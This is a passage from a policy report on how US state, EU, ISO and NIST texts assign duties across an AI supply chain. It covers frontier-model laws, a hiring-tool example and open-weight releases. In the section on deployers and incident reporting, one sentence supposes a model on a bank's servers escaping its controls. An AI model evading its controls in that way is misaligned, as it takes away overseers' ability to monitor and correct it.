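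Illinois also requires an independent audit, which *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes as a significant step beyond the other two states. The auditor must have no financial interest in the developer and can see unredacted documents. It reports whether the developer has substantially complied and assesses the developer's internal controls. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. The auditor can therefore show that a developer has ignored its own framework, but a developer with a weak framework can still pass.

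Smaller frontier developers have fewer duties. They must publish a short report when they release a model, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. In California and New York, however, the penalties for breaching these duties apply only to large frontier developers. The penalty clause in Illinois's engrossed bill, the version the first chamber passed, has the same limit. A smaller developer that conceals an incident has broken the law, but these clauses give the attorney general no penalty to seek, even if the company is easy to find. An attorney general might try to use general consumer protection law instead.

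### Modified models

All three laws add up the compute for the original training run and any later changes that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". This works well when a single company both trains and modifies the model. If it trains a model with 9×10^25 operations and later improves it with another 2×10^25, the total of 1.1×10^26 makes the company a frontier developer.

The result is less clear when another company makes the improvement. The definition of a frontier model counts the original training run without specifying who must have done it, so the improved model may well be a frontier model. But in California and New York, a frontier developer is a person who "has used, or intends to use" that much computing power. The first company used 9×10^25 operations and the second 2×10^25. If each company's use is counted separately, neither would be a frontier developer,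 even though the model is a frontier model. The EU's rules allow the same division of work at a tenth of the scale.

Illinois's definition of a frontier developer leaves out the words about what the person has used. It covers a person who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications", and those specifications count the computing power used in the original training run. Someone who fine-tunes a model that is already above 10^26 operations could therefore count as a frontier developer, however small the change. Illinois probably did not intend this. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that the act closely tracks the other states' definitions and thresholds. Still, a small company that fine-tunes a frontier model cannot be sure from the text alone whether it counts as a frontier developer.

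A frontier developer must publish a new report when it releases a "substantially modified" version of its model. None of the three laws defines how much change is substantial or offers a numerical guide like the EU's one-third test. Each large frontier developer explains in its framework how it decides, but smaller ones have no framework, so they have no stated test.

New York's rewrite of the RAISE Act also removed a rule that covered some models distilled from frontier models. In distillation, developers train a new model on the output of a stronger one, which can transfer much of the stronger model's ability with a small fraction of the original compute. The amended act does not mention distillation, so a distilled model is now a frontier model only if its own training uses more than 10^26 operations.

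### No duties for those who use frontier models

None of the three laws defines a deployer. They define "deploy" as making a frontier model available to a third party, which an EU lawyer would call placing it on the market. A hospital that uses a frontier model for its patients does not deploy it under this definition. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* said New York's earlier version did not regulate deployers or ordinary users as a separate class, and the rewrite did not add one.

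One clause in New York's act is most likely badly worded and meant only for large frontier developers. It allows a penalty of $1,000 a day if "any person" develops, deploys or operates a "large frontier model" in the state without a disclosure statement on file. That could include a company that runs someone else's frontier model on its own servers. But the same section requires only large frontier developers to file a statement, and the act never defines a "large frontier model". Illinois copied the clause into its bill almost word for word.

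The absence of a deployer role matters most for incident reporting. A frontier developer can report only what it discovers. If a bank notices that a model running on the bank's servers has escaped its controls, the bank can report this to the state, as any member of the public can, but it doesn't have to tell the state or the developer. By contrast, the EU Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to tell the provider immediately about serious incidents.

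Companies that build products on these models also get little information under the frontier laws. The published report must include the model's intended uses, supported languages and any general restrictions on use. Large frontier developers add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. A software firm could not learn from these disclosures how the model treats older job applicants, and neither the frontier laws nor Colorado's act requires the model's developer to answer if the firm asks.

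California's legislators left some of this out deliberately. The opening section of SB 53 says they wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but acknowledges that those companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future and that the state may then need more legislation. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the act's definitions, considering whether companies can tell before training if the law will cover them and whether outsiders can check the answer. The act explains its choice of developers but not why it leaves out the companies that use their models.

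### Federal attempts to override state laws

Federal law can override, or "pre-empt", state law, and both Congress and the Trump administration have looked for ways to limit state AI rules. The most direct action so far came in April 2026, when the Justice Department moved to join a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado's 2024 act. The department argued that the act violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection because it made companies prevent unintentional differences between groups while permitting some discrimination meant to advance diversity. Colorado's replacement act no longer contains the duty of care at the centre of that argument, so opponents would need other grounds to challenge its notice and documentation requirements.

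Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) has opposed every federal move to pre-empt state AI laws since December 2025 and maintains that no president or agency can erase them. The claim is right about a president acting alone, but agencies can override state law where Congress has given them that power.

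Congress could preempt state AI laws directly. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) reported on a draft bill that would have suspended state laws related to AI development. The draft came from Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Congress has not enacted it, so the state laws still stand.

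A ban on state AI laws that covered only "development" would probably block the frontier laws, which regulate little else. Colorado's act might lose its duties for developers but keep those for deployers. Employers would then still have to explain their decisions to rejected applicants, but developers could choose what information to give employers.

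## The same supply chain classified under each set of roles

The main sets of roles classify the Vendor and the Employer in the hiring example in mostly the same way, but they differ on the companies that supplied the model. In the table, a question mark means that lawyers or auditors could reasonably disagree.

| Party | ISO/IEC 22989 | NIST | EU AI Act | Colorado's 2026 act | Frontier laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
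| Lab | Producer (developer); also a provider? | AI design, development and testing | Provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | None? | None |
| Host | Provider, partner or none? | Third-party entity? | None | None | None |
| Tuner | Producer (developer) | AI development | Supplier to the Vendor; also a model provider? | Developer or none? | None |
| Vendor | Producer and provider | AI design, development and deployment | Provider of a high-risk system | Developer | None |
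| Employer | Customer and user | Procurement, deployment, operation and monitoring | Deployer | Deployer | None |
| Applicant | Subject | Affected individual | Affected person | Person entitled to notices | None |

### The disputed cells

Pivot Point Security quotes a definition of the ISO provider as an organisation that supplies products or services that use AI systems. The Lab supplies a file of weights, which does not use an AI system. The Lab is certainly an ISO producer, and it could also claim to be a platform provider because other companies build AI systems from its model.

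The consultancy also counts cloud hosts and data-centre operators as ISO providers. That label fits a cloud company that runs AI for its customers better than it fits the Host, which only stores files. The Host might equally be an ISO partner or have no ISO role. NIST's term "third-party entity" is broad enough to include the Host, but it carries no duty.

The Tuner's training run is too small to make it an EU model provider under the one-third test, so it could count as one only if the argument about renaming modified models is correct.

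In Colorado, the maker of a component is a developer only if it intends or markets the component for use in technology for decisions about people. The Lab's general-purpose model probably fails that test. The Tuner's version would pass if the Tuner had trained it to rank job applicants and advertised it for that purpose. A developer must also do business in the state, and it is doubtful that either company does if it only offers free downloads.

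The frontier column is empty because the Lab used 4×10^25 operations, 40% of the threshold in California, New York and Illinois. If the Lab had used 2×10^26 operations, it would be a frontier developer in all three states, and Illinois's wording might make the Tuner one as well. The other four parties would still have no role.

### Duties that nobody can be made to perform

| Duty or task | Text | Gap |
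|---|---|---|
| Document the Tuner's changes to the model | EU AI Act | Unassigned: the Tuner is probably not a model provider |
| Check the Lab's paperwork before offering its model for download | EU AI Act | Unassigned: importers and distributors handle systems, and the Host has only a model |
| Document the Lab's model and assess its systemic risks | EU AI Act | Unenforceable if the Lab ignores the Act from abroad |
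| Agree in writing on the information the Vendor needs | EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Unperformable: the Lab and the Tuner do not know the Vendor |
| Watch the product's results for bias | EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Doubly assigned to the Vendor and the Employer; unperformable for the Employer alone |
| Test the product for bias before using it | Colorado | Unassigned: the 2026 act dropped the duty |
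| Tell the Vendor how others trained its model | Colorado | Unassigned: developers owe documents only to deployers |
| Have an informed person reconsider a rejection | Colorado | Unperformable if the Vendor's documents omit the main factors behind the score |
| Assess the Lab's model for catastrophic risks | Frontier laws | Unassigned: the model is below the threshold |
| Compare the scores of older and younger applicants | ISO and NIST | Unassigned unless a contract names a company |

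The last entry matters only if a law or a contract relies on the ISO standards or NIST's guidance.

### Words that mislead

A reseller that sells the Vendor's tool under the Vendor's name is a provider under ISO's definitions but not under the EU Act's. If the reseller's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate describes it as an "AI provider", the Employer might report a serious incident to the reseller, although the EU Act requires the Employer to tell the Vendor first.

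*AI roles according to ISO 42001 and the EU AI Act*, a guide by the consultancy Advisera, calls the EU definition of a provider narrower than the ISO one. This is true for resellers, but a company that builds a screening tool for its own recruitment is an EU provider even though it doesn't supply the tool to anyone. If it relied on the guide, such a company could overlook its heaviest duties.

"Developer" suggests someone who writes software. A developer as ISO defines the term usually does, often as a contractor, but a developer under Colorado's act may be a reseller that writes no software. Such a company could wrongly conclude that the act does not apply to it. A reader of California's frontier law could make the opposite mistake and assume that "developers" covers every software firm, so that all of them must publish a safety framework.

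A **deployer** uses AI under the EU and Colorado laws, but in ISO/IEC 42001 it is a kind of producer. Advisera's table lists deployers among the ISO producers in one row and matches the EU deployer with the ISO customer in the next. Both entries are right, but a reader who goes by the word "deployer" alone will match the wrong roles. A hospital that looks up its duties as a "deployer" in California's frontier law will find rules for the company that made the model.

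"**User**" still appears in European standards work, even though legislators removed it from the role definitions. The European Commission's list of requested standards includes one on information for "users of AI systems", but the corresponding duty in Article 13 of the Act is to inform deployers. A standards writer who took "users" to mean job applicants would prepare simple notices for them instead of the technical instructions the Employer needs.

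In NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001, an **operator** is someone who runs a system, but the EU Act uses the term for all six of its roles. Because the Vendor, the Employer and any importer are all operators under the Act, a contract that requires "the operator" to keep the logs does not specify which of them must do so, though it may seem clear to an engineer.

### Separate laws can differ without leaving a gap

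A company that operates in Ireland and Colorado can obey both the EU Act and Colorado's AI law, because neither forbids what the other requires. The Employer is a deployer under both laws, while the Vendor is a provider under the EU Act and a developer under Colorado's law. They have to prepare two sets of documents. The gaps listed under each law would remain if the other law did not exist.

One law can help fill a gap in another. Colorado requires the Vendor to disclose known limitations but doesn't require it to look for any. From December 2027, the EU Act will require the Vendor to test new versions of its product. If a test shows that older applicants score lower, the Vendor will know of a limitation that it must disclose in Colorado. The Vendor might still argue that results for European applicants aren't evidence about American ones, or that it sells a different version in Colorado.

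Conflicting definitions can cause harm when a law, standard or contract borrows a term or test from another text. The drafters of the borrowing text may then rely on a division of responsibility that the other text doesn't contain.

### Legal defences for following NIST or ISO

Texas's AI act protects a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review if it substantially complies with NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised framework. Colorado's 2024 act contained a similar defence for companies that found and fixed a violation while following NIST's framework or ISO/IEC 42001.

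These defences protect a company based on its internal practices. The Vendor and the Employer could both have good procedures while each leaves the other to compare applicants' scores. However, a company that never compared the scores has not discovered a violation, so it could not use this defence. The rule gives a company some reason to compare them, but it doesn't determine which company should.

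The 2024 act's other use of the frameworks could have caused more trouble. The act required deployers to have a reasonable risk management programme, with reasonableness depending partly on NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001. The Employer would have had to work out which of NIST's ten tasks belong to a deployer, which the framework does not specify. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would not have settled the question either, because a company chooses which parts of its business the certificate covers.

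These links matter little at present. Colorado's new act drops the requirement for a risk programme, and a company whose tool discriminates by accident doesn't need the Texas defence, because Texas bans only intentional discrimination. The problem would return if another state required companies to prevent accidental bias and also gave them a defence for following a framework.

### How European standards avoid the ISO definitions

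The risk is greater in Europe because, as the European Commission explains, authorities there have to prove that a company following a harmonised standard did not comply. A standard that used "provider" in the ISO sense could therefore assign duties to the wrong company.

The drafters have mostly avoided this. The Commission considers that the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 do not match the quality management system the Act requires, so it asked for a new standard. The draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), copies its definitions of "provider" and "deployer" from the Act almost word for word. Where it borrows passages from ISO/IEC 42001, such as one on correcting failures, it addresses them to "the provider". In the draft, "quality" means compliance with the Act, whereas in the general ISO standard on quality management it also includes what customers expect.

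The draft would also give the Vendor and the Employer each a definite part in watching for bias, a duty they both hold. If a provider cannot detect problems without the deployer's help, it must include suitable monitoring requirements in its instructions where needed to reduce risk. The Vendor might then have to tell the Employer to compare scores by age group, and the Act requires deployers to follow the instructions. But the standard is voluntary, and the October 2025 text may change before publication.

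The draft's rules on suppliers are harder to apply to the Tuner. A provider must set criteria for choosing suppliers, monitor their performance and keep what they supply under the control of its quality management system. The Vendor can test a model it has downloaded, but it cannot monitor the work of a company it has no contract with. Tests might show that the model marks down older applicants, but not which training data caused this.

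The ISO/IEC vocabulary also remains a European standard, so companies will encounter both meanings of "provider". A planned CEN-CENELEC report, *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act*, will explain the main terms used in the harmonised standards. It will contain no requirements, and following it will not create a presumption that a company complies with the Act.

### Contracts that borrow role names

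Conflicting definitions are a greater risk in contracts than in standards, because the companies may not discover that they understood a word differently until something goes wrong. Suppose the Employer's contract states that "the developer" will explain how it trained the model. The Employer, using Colorado's definition, expects the Vendor to do this. The Vendor, using the ISO definition, points to the Tuner, which never signed the contract. Although each definition is clear by itself, the conflict between them leaves the task unassigned.

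*Toward Identifying Role-Aligned AI Governance Needs in Mixed-Trust Environments*, by Shrestha, Harrell and colleagues, cites earlier research showing that unclear roles can let powerful organisations shift responsibility to contractors, users or junior staff. Vague terms may therefore favour large vendors, which have more lawyers than most of their customers and often write the contract.

The simplest solution is for the contract to name the company and the task, as in "the Vendor will compare scores by age group every three months". If a contract has to use a role, it can also say where that role is defined, as in "the provider, as defined in the EU AI Act". Neither solution helps if the only company with the information is not a party to the contract.

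### Published comparisons between the texts

Several organisations have published "crosswalks", which match parts of one text to parts of another. NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* lists twelve, most by outside organisations. NIST checks that they represent its framework accurately but does not endorse the texts it is matched with. The crosswalks that cover ISO/IEC standards mainly match activities, so they are of limited use to a company trying to identify its role.

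*Crosswalk between NIST AI RMF 1.0 and ISO/IEC 5338:2023*, by the US standards committee INCITS, also covers the ISO/IEC 5339 guide. It compares the people in NIST's framework with those in that guide in one sentence, which calls them "similar". It also links NIST's "measure" function to the perspective of those who use AI. A company that read this as a division of labour might leave testing to its customers, although developers have to test as well.

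NIST publishes a comparison, written by Microsoft, of its AI RMF with ISO/IEC 42001. One NIST recommendation calls for regular review of risk management and clearly defined roles in the organisation. Microsoft matches it to the ISO clauses on assessing risks, treating them and assessing a system's impact. A company could follow all three clauses without agreeing on anything with its suppliers. INCITS's *Crosswalk NIST AI RMF (1.0) and ISO/IEC 23894:2023* (2025) does include a clause on assigning roles, but only for roles within an organisation.

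Japan's guidelines for business would allow a closer comparison because they have separate appendices for AI developers, AI providers and business users, but NIST's *Crosswalk 2* compares them with NIST's framework by topic. It notes no differences for 33 of the 39 topics, including accountability, supply chains and third parties, but warns that differences may still exist. One obvious difference is that Japan's guidelines address three kinds of business, while NIST's framework describes tasks.

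The App Association's *AI Roles & Interdependency Framework*, from a body that represents small technology companies, does compare roles. It divides developers into four groups: those who make foundation models, general AI platforms, platforms for one industry, and finished products. This separates the Lab from the Vendor. But all four groups get the same seven NIST tasks. AI design and AI development appear nowhere in the table, presumably by mistake, so it assigns nobody responsibility for building the AI. It assigns "AI deployment" to developers, deploying organisations and end users.

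Academic reviews tend to add new roles. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) draws on 122 studies and 12 regulatory and standards documents to examine who answers for harm caused by language models. It sorts the organisations and people involved into providers, integrators, deployers and overseers. The Vendor is an integrator in this scheme but a provider under the EU Act. The review also finds that the literature often calls for human oversight without specifying who should review a decision, on what evidence and with what power to overrule it. It gives August 2026 as the start of the EU's high-risk duties, which does not account for the postponement.

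### Roles inside a company

Shrestha and colleagues, who work at the US Army's cyber institute, looked for this missing detail in guidance for organisations. Their literature search found 2,020 studies, of which they screened 123. They kept the 14 that met their criteria and had at least five citations, and added four publications from a web search. From these 18 texts, they recorded what governance leaders, engineers, and the staff who operate and maintain systems are expected to do.

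The guidance was clearest that leaders should set policies and establish accountability. It rarely specified who may accept a remaining risk, decide that a system is ready or order its suspension. It also did not specify what evidence leaders should demand from engineers before deciding. The selection of guidance was small and favoured well-cited work, so newer guidance may be more specific.

The EU Act clearly makes the Employer responsible for suspending the hiring tool if it presents a risk. But if nobody knows whether a recruiter, a personnel manager or the board can give the order, the tool may stay in use. The paper found that this problem is worse where security rules or contracts prevent staff from seeing one another's records.

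### A recruitment tool examined from both sides

*Transparent Information Flow Modeling for Role-Aware AI Act Assessment* (Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang, 2026) examines a real hiring tool together with the municipality that was considering using it. The tool interviews candidates by chat, scores their answers and ranks them. The researchers studied the provider's documents, watched a demonstration and held four interviews about the tool, then held ten more about the municipality's existing recruitment process. They drew diagrams of the information available at each step, the person or program that used it, and the resulting decision, and then combined the diagrams.

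The provider's tests had detected no gender or ethnic bias in its most frequently used scoring models. The diagrams showed that the tool sometimes passed scoring to human assessors outside the municipality, where such tests could miss bias. These assessors read whole interviews instead of separate answers, which gave them more opportunity for bias. Recruiters could not see whether a person or a model had produced a score, and the provider's risk management did not fully cover the human assessors.

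The provider also described the tool as support for recruiters, who would make the decisions. But recruiters could not change a score or adjust the ranking. When there were many applicants, accepting the ranking was much easier than checking it. The researchers concluded that by describing the tool this way, the provider promoted human oversight and, intentionally or not, shifted responsibility to the municipality.

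They compared three ways of using the product:

- The tool screens out some candidates, and recruiters assess the rest without seeing its scores.
- Recruiters see the scores alongside their own video interviews, with no rule for combining the two.
- The tool replaces the interviews and produces the shortlist.

In all three cases, the municipality is the EU deployer and the company is the provider. But recruiters have much less influence in the third case than in the first, and responsibility in the second is unclear because nobody has decided how much the score should count. The EU role names cannot show these differences, even though every party uses the same law and definitions.

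Three months later, the municipality had added formal checkpoints and records to its recruitment process. This is only one case, and the researchers did not test whether an ordinary checklist would have found the same problems. The paper discloses that Brännström co-owns the auditing firm that carried out the paid assessment.

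## Open-weight releases

The municipality that examined the recruitment tool could question its supplier before deciding whether to use it. The Tuner downloaded a file that was available to anyone and had no dealings with the Lab.

Most of the roles described so far are based on the assumption that a supplier knows its customers and can still correct or withdraw its product after supplying it. A company that runs a model on its own servers can see which accounts use it, replace it with a corrected version and close the account of anyone who misuses it. Once a company publishes the weights, it can't do any of these things for the copies that other people hold.

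The EU Act's definitions rest on the same assumption. In the marked-up text of the Act in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), "recall" means getting an AI system back from its deployers or disabling it, and "withdrawal" means stopping a system that is still in the supply chain. Both definitions cover only systems, although the Commission can also ask a provider to recall a general-purpose model. If the Commission asked the Lab to do this, the Lab could delete its files from the Host's site, but it could not delete the Vendor's copy or find out that the Vendor has one.

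### What the Lab still owes

On paper, the Lab keeps all of its duties after publishing the weights, because the European Commission applies the additional duties for systemic-risk models to open-source models too. In practice, some of these duties are much harder to fulfil than others once the weights are public.

| The Lab's EU duty | After release |
|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | Remains; the Lab has the records |
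| Give documentation to companies that build systems | Remains; the Lab can publish it next to the weights |
| Have a copyright policy and summarise the training content | Remains |
| Evaluate the model and assess its systemic risks | Remains for the Lab's own version; impossible for every altered copy |
| Reduce those risks | Possible mainly before release |
| Report serious incidents | Remains, but the Lab cannot see how people use the model |
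| Protect the weights against theft | Lapses under the code of practice |

People who have the weights can remove the safeguards the developer built in. The Lab's risk assessment is therefore realistic only if it also covers the model without those safeguards, and the Lab has to do the assessment while it can still decide not to publish the weights.

Incident reporting depends on someone telling the Lab, which trained the underlying model. The Employer's duty to report incidents does not require it to tell the Lab, and the Vendor may have no contact there.

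Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which *AI Act Documents* reproduces, signatories have to protect a model from theft only until they publish its parameters or securely delete them. The code also exempts any model that is less capable than at least one model people can already download. By publishing a strong model, the Lab could therefore release its competitors from their commitment to protect weaker ones. The reasoning is that a thief gains little from stealing something worse than a free download. This is less convincing if the stolen model is weaker overall but better at one dangerous task, and the exemption gives no method for comparing two such models.

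### The exemption for open-source systems

Article 2(12) exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences from the whole Act, unless they are placed on the market or put into service as high-risk systems, or fall under the bans in Article 5 or the transparency rules in Article 50. An open-source spelling checker is therefore exempt, but a company that offers an open-source tool for ranking job applicants has the same duties as the Vendor.

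The exemption removes less than it seems to, because most of the Act's duties for systems apply only in these three cases anyway.

The 2026 amendments by the European Parliament and Council extended the bans to systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, so an open-source licence is no defence for a program made to generate them. But the Act regulates AI systems and general-purpose models, and a model that can make only one kind of image is not general-purpose. Read literally, the Act has no rule for someone who publishes only the weights of such a model, without an interface, though criminal law may well apply.

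### The exemption for open-source models

Article 53(2) exempts providers of open-weight general-purpose models from keeping technical documentation for the authorities and from giving documentation to companies that build systems with the models. Article 54 similarly exempts providers outside the EU from appointing a representative there. Exempt providers still need a copyright policy and a summary of their training content, because publishing weights does not reveal what data went into them.

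The Commission's guidelines set out the conditions:

- **Licence.** Anyone must be free to obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. The licence may require users to credit the developer or to pass on the model under the same terms.
- **Payment.** The provider may not charge for the model in any form. Paid support is acceptable if it is optional.
- **Publication.** The weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model must all be public.

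Many licences that people call "open" fail the first condition, because the guidelines rule out licences that allow only research or non-commercial use, forbid redistribution, or require a separate licence once a product passes a certain number of users. Under the second condition, a provider counts as charging for its model if it offers the model only on its own site and shows advertisements there. It also counts as charging if it collects personal data from people who download the model, unless it uses the data strictly for security.

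The guidelines are less clear about acceptable-use policies, which forbid certain uses. One paragraph permits no restrictions on use beyond requiring credit and matching licence terms, but a later one allows specific, proportionate restrictions on uses that would pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. A ban on using the model for weapons development should therefore be allowed. A ban on using it for recruitment might be allowed, since the Act treats recruitment as high-risk, but a ban on use by competitors would not.

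*Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of downloads from Hugging Face, the best-known public hub for AI models, found that licences with acceptable-use policies were replacing unrestricted ones. For a growing share of downloads, the exemption may depend on how the developer worded the policy.

None of this helps the Lab, because the exemption for models does not cover those with systemic risk. If the Lab had trained its model with 9×10^24 operations instead of 4×10^25, it could have qualified. The Vendor would then have had no right to documentation from the Lab. It would still have had the public information on usage, which must at least cover the model's inputs and outputs, capabilities, limitations and technical requirements. But it would have had only the public summary to tell it where the data came from. Irish or EU officials would have had no representative of the Lab to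 contact.

### The Host

Of everyone in the chain, only the Host can count downloads, require developers to fill in a form before they upload, show which model derives from which, and remove a file from the place where most people would look for it. It could also ask people to identify themselves before they download a model. The Commission accepts reasonable user verification, so a model behind such a check can still qualify as open-source.

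The EU Act does not require the Host to do any of this, because the Host stores only a model and not a system. If the Vendor uploaded its finished hiring tool to the same site, the Host might become a distributor of the tool and have to check its markings and documents.

The Act also leaves the EU's rules on online intermediaries in place. Under the Digital Services Act, a company that stores other people's files is not liable for illegal files it doesn't know about, provided it acts promptly once it learns of them. It also has no general duty to monitor uploads. An authority could notify the Host that the Lab's model breaches the AI Act and argue that this makes the files illegal content. If the Host agreed, it would take down the Lab's page, but copies elsewhere would remain.

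There are good reasons to limit hosts' duties. A site with two million models can't evaluate each of them, and a host that faced fines for its users' mistakes would probably refuse small developers first. Hosts could much more easily require certain information at upload, and evidence from public hubs suggests that developers seldom provide it unprompted.

### What developers record on public hubs

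With no contract, the Vendor depends on what the Lab and the Tuner wrote on the Host's pages. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) covers 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face. Only 29.6% name a base model in their metadata, and 7.1% name their training datasets. Some omissions are harmless, since a model trained from scratch has no base model. The total also includes many experiments that nobody uses, and fewer than 8% of the models had received a "like".

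*When Models Meet Users* (2026) summarises earlier studies with similar findings. In a sample of 159,000 models, 14% disclosed their training datasets, 32% specified a licence and 18% reported on bias, the information the Vendor would most need. In another study, of 1.82 million models, 96% had at least one critical field missing or wrong. The 96% figure is less alarming than it looks, because a model with nine correct fields and one blank counts the same as a model with no correct fields.

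*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (2026), which concentrated on models with visible reuse, gives a better idea of what a buyer would find. It scored 97,940 automatically generated "bills of materials", machine-readable lists of what a product contains. The required fields, which identify the model, were complete in every case. The metadata scored 40% on average, and the model cards, which are developers' descriptions of their models, were also weak. The metadata scores hardly varied between models, which suggests that the same fields were empty almost everywhere, perhaps because the hub doesn't ask for them. If so, the Host could fix more of the problem than individual developers could.

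Documentation gets worse as developers alter and re-release models. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) traces families of models among 1.86 million on Hugging Face, comparing each altered model with its parent. Later generations had shorter model cards that relied more on templates and automatically generated text. According to *Economies of Open Intelligence*, 7% of downloads go to models that developers have altered in at least two rounds, a longer chain than the one in the hiring example.

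In the family trees, licences also drifted from restrictive commercial terms towards permissive ones, or towards "copyleft" ones, which require later versions to stay under the same terms. Another study found that acceptable-use policies were spreading, but it follows shares of downloads over time rather than comparing models with their parents, so both findings may hold. Large developers may be adding restrictions while the people who alter their models drop them. A modifier usually has no right to remove the original developer's conditions, but someone who sees only the altered model may never learn of them.

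If the missing condition excluded the EU, the Vendor could count as the model's provider, which could be expensive. Even a careful Vendor might struggle to check whether a condition is missing. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* reports that 93.4% of 6,664 models in the supply chains it traces had no licence file. Many of their developers may have named a licence elsewhere on the model's page, but the name alone does not show which conditions an earlier developer added.

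*Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) presents a method for estimating how developers altered a model and which licence applies when this information is missing. Filling in the missing metadata left the percentage of licence conflicts about the same but raised their total number, because it revealed many more relationships between models. The method could help a host or a regulator, but a Vendor that relied on it would be basing its legal position on an estimate.

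### Small modifiers and private users

The Tuner's training run is far too small to make it a model provider under the one-third test. The Commission considers who controls the weights when deciding who modified a model. If the Lab had kept its model on its own servers and the Tuner had trained it through the Lab's service, the Commission might have treated the modification as the Lab's own, and the Lab would then have had to document it. Because the Lab published the weights, the modification is the Tuner's, and no one has to document it.

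Developers can also make a new model by merging the weights of two published ones. To decide whether a model has systemic risk, the Commission counts the compute that went into all the weights combined in it. Merging two models trained with 6×10^24 operations each would therefore produce a model with 1.2×10^25, above the EU threshold. But the developer who merged them used almost no compute, and so may not be a provider under the one-third test. The guidelines do not clearly explain how these two rules apply together. On one reading, the merged model is presumed to have systemic risk but has no provider.

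Hobbyists may be outside the Act for a different reason. Supplying a model counts as making it available on the EU market only if it is done "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not anyone pays. Someone who alters models for fun and shares them may therefore not be a provider, even if the change is large. This condition suits volunteers, but a popular model uploaded by a student can spread as widely as one uploaded by a company.

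A private user has no duties as a deployer, whether they use an online chatbot or run published weights on a home computer. The company that runs the chatbot is still a provider and can close the user's account, but no company monitors what the user does with the weights at home or could intervene.

### Who should answer for a released model

On 24 July 2026, a group of technology companies published an open letter supporting open weights, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). By 3 August, more than 270 companies and organisations had signed, including Mistral, which releases models; Hugging Face, which hosts them; and Workday, which sells software to personnel departments. Google and OpenAI joined within days although both sell mostly closed models, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), but Anthropic did not sign.

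The signatories argue that open models let outsiders find and fix weaknesses, and that defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers'. They add that closed models are not automatically safe, since they can be stolen and can fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect. They also concede that the original developer cannot control released weights, and that altered versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". They ask policymakers to avoid premature restrictions but do not say who should be responsible for an altered version.

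Slater (2026), in *Supporting Openness & Safety*, proposes that a party's obligations should reflect its actual knowledge and control, and that the law should not require developers to monitor everything others do with their work. Many harms depend on how and where someone uses a model, which its original developer cannot know.

This fits the Applicant's case well. The Lab could not have known that its model would rank job applicants in Ireland, while the Vendor knew what the product was for and could test it. The principle would reduce some open-source developers' duties but increase others'. The Tuner knows what data it used and controlled the training, so on Slater's test it should document its changes, which is more than current EU law requires of it. Tying duties to actual knowledge is also risky, because a company can then reduce its duties by choosing not to investigate.

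Critics of open releases reply that the developer who publishes the weights is the last party able to reduce the risk. Before release, the developer can test the model, keep dangerous material out of the training data, publish a weaker version or publish nothing. Nobody has those options afterwards. If duties depended on control at the time of the harm, a company could avoid them by publishing the weights, so these critics would base duties on the control the developer had just before release.

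This argument is strongest where the danger comes from the model's abilities much more than the setting, as with help for a cyberattack. It is much weaker for a biased shortlist, which the Lab could not have prevented by testing for dangerous abilities. Supporters of open release can also answer that withholding a model achieves little if an equally capable one is already available. The code of practice applies similar reasoning to model theft. But each release then helps to justify the next, and no single developer has to account for their combined effect.

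### California redraws a role

Legislators can respond to open distribution by changing the definition of a role, as California did outside AI. Its Digital Age Assurance Act, enacted in 2025, applies from January 2027 and requires an "operating system provider" to ask for the user's age when someone sets up an account on a device. The system then passes an age bracket to the user's applications. Penalties are up to $2,500 per affected child for negligent violations and $7,500 for intentional ones, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis.

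Apple or Microsoft could comply without much difficulty. But volunteers who maintain a version of Linux, a free operating system, may have no user accounts, and anyone could delete an age check from their code. Slater says open-source developers and organisations warned legislators that smaller projects might have to stop serving users in the state.

The California Legislature responded with *California Assembly Bill 1856* (2026), which excludes from its definition of an operating system provider anyone who distributes an operating system or application under terms that let recipients "copy, redistribute, and modify the software". The bill also excludes software components that are not offered to consumers as separate applications. The Senate passed it 39 to 0 on 26 August, and the Assembly approved the final text 69 to 0 the next day, sending it to the governor (CyberInsider, 2026). Colorado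 took a similar approach in its own age law, according to Slater. EFF, a digital-rights group, favoured the open-source exemption but opposed other parts of an earlier version of the California bill.

The new definition is easy to apply because anyone can read a licence, but a licence does not establish who controls a product. A manufacturer that sells laptops with Linux, creates the user accounts and sends out every update could easily ask for the buyer's age, yet it may be exempt because its customers are free to copy and modify the software. Taken literally, the definition would also exempt a company that controls a closed operating system if it distributed any one application under an open licence. A court would almost certainly reject that reading, but a definition based on control would have avoided the problem.

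On exempt systems, nobody has to send the age signal, so applications that rely on it will receive none. The legislature knowingly chose not to assign that duty to anyone. It could reasonably accept this for an operating system, since a missing signal mainly affects the child using that computer, and a parent can choose another. The same exemption would be harder to defend for AI models, because people like the Applicant bear the consequences of a model they never chose and may not know exists.

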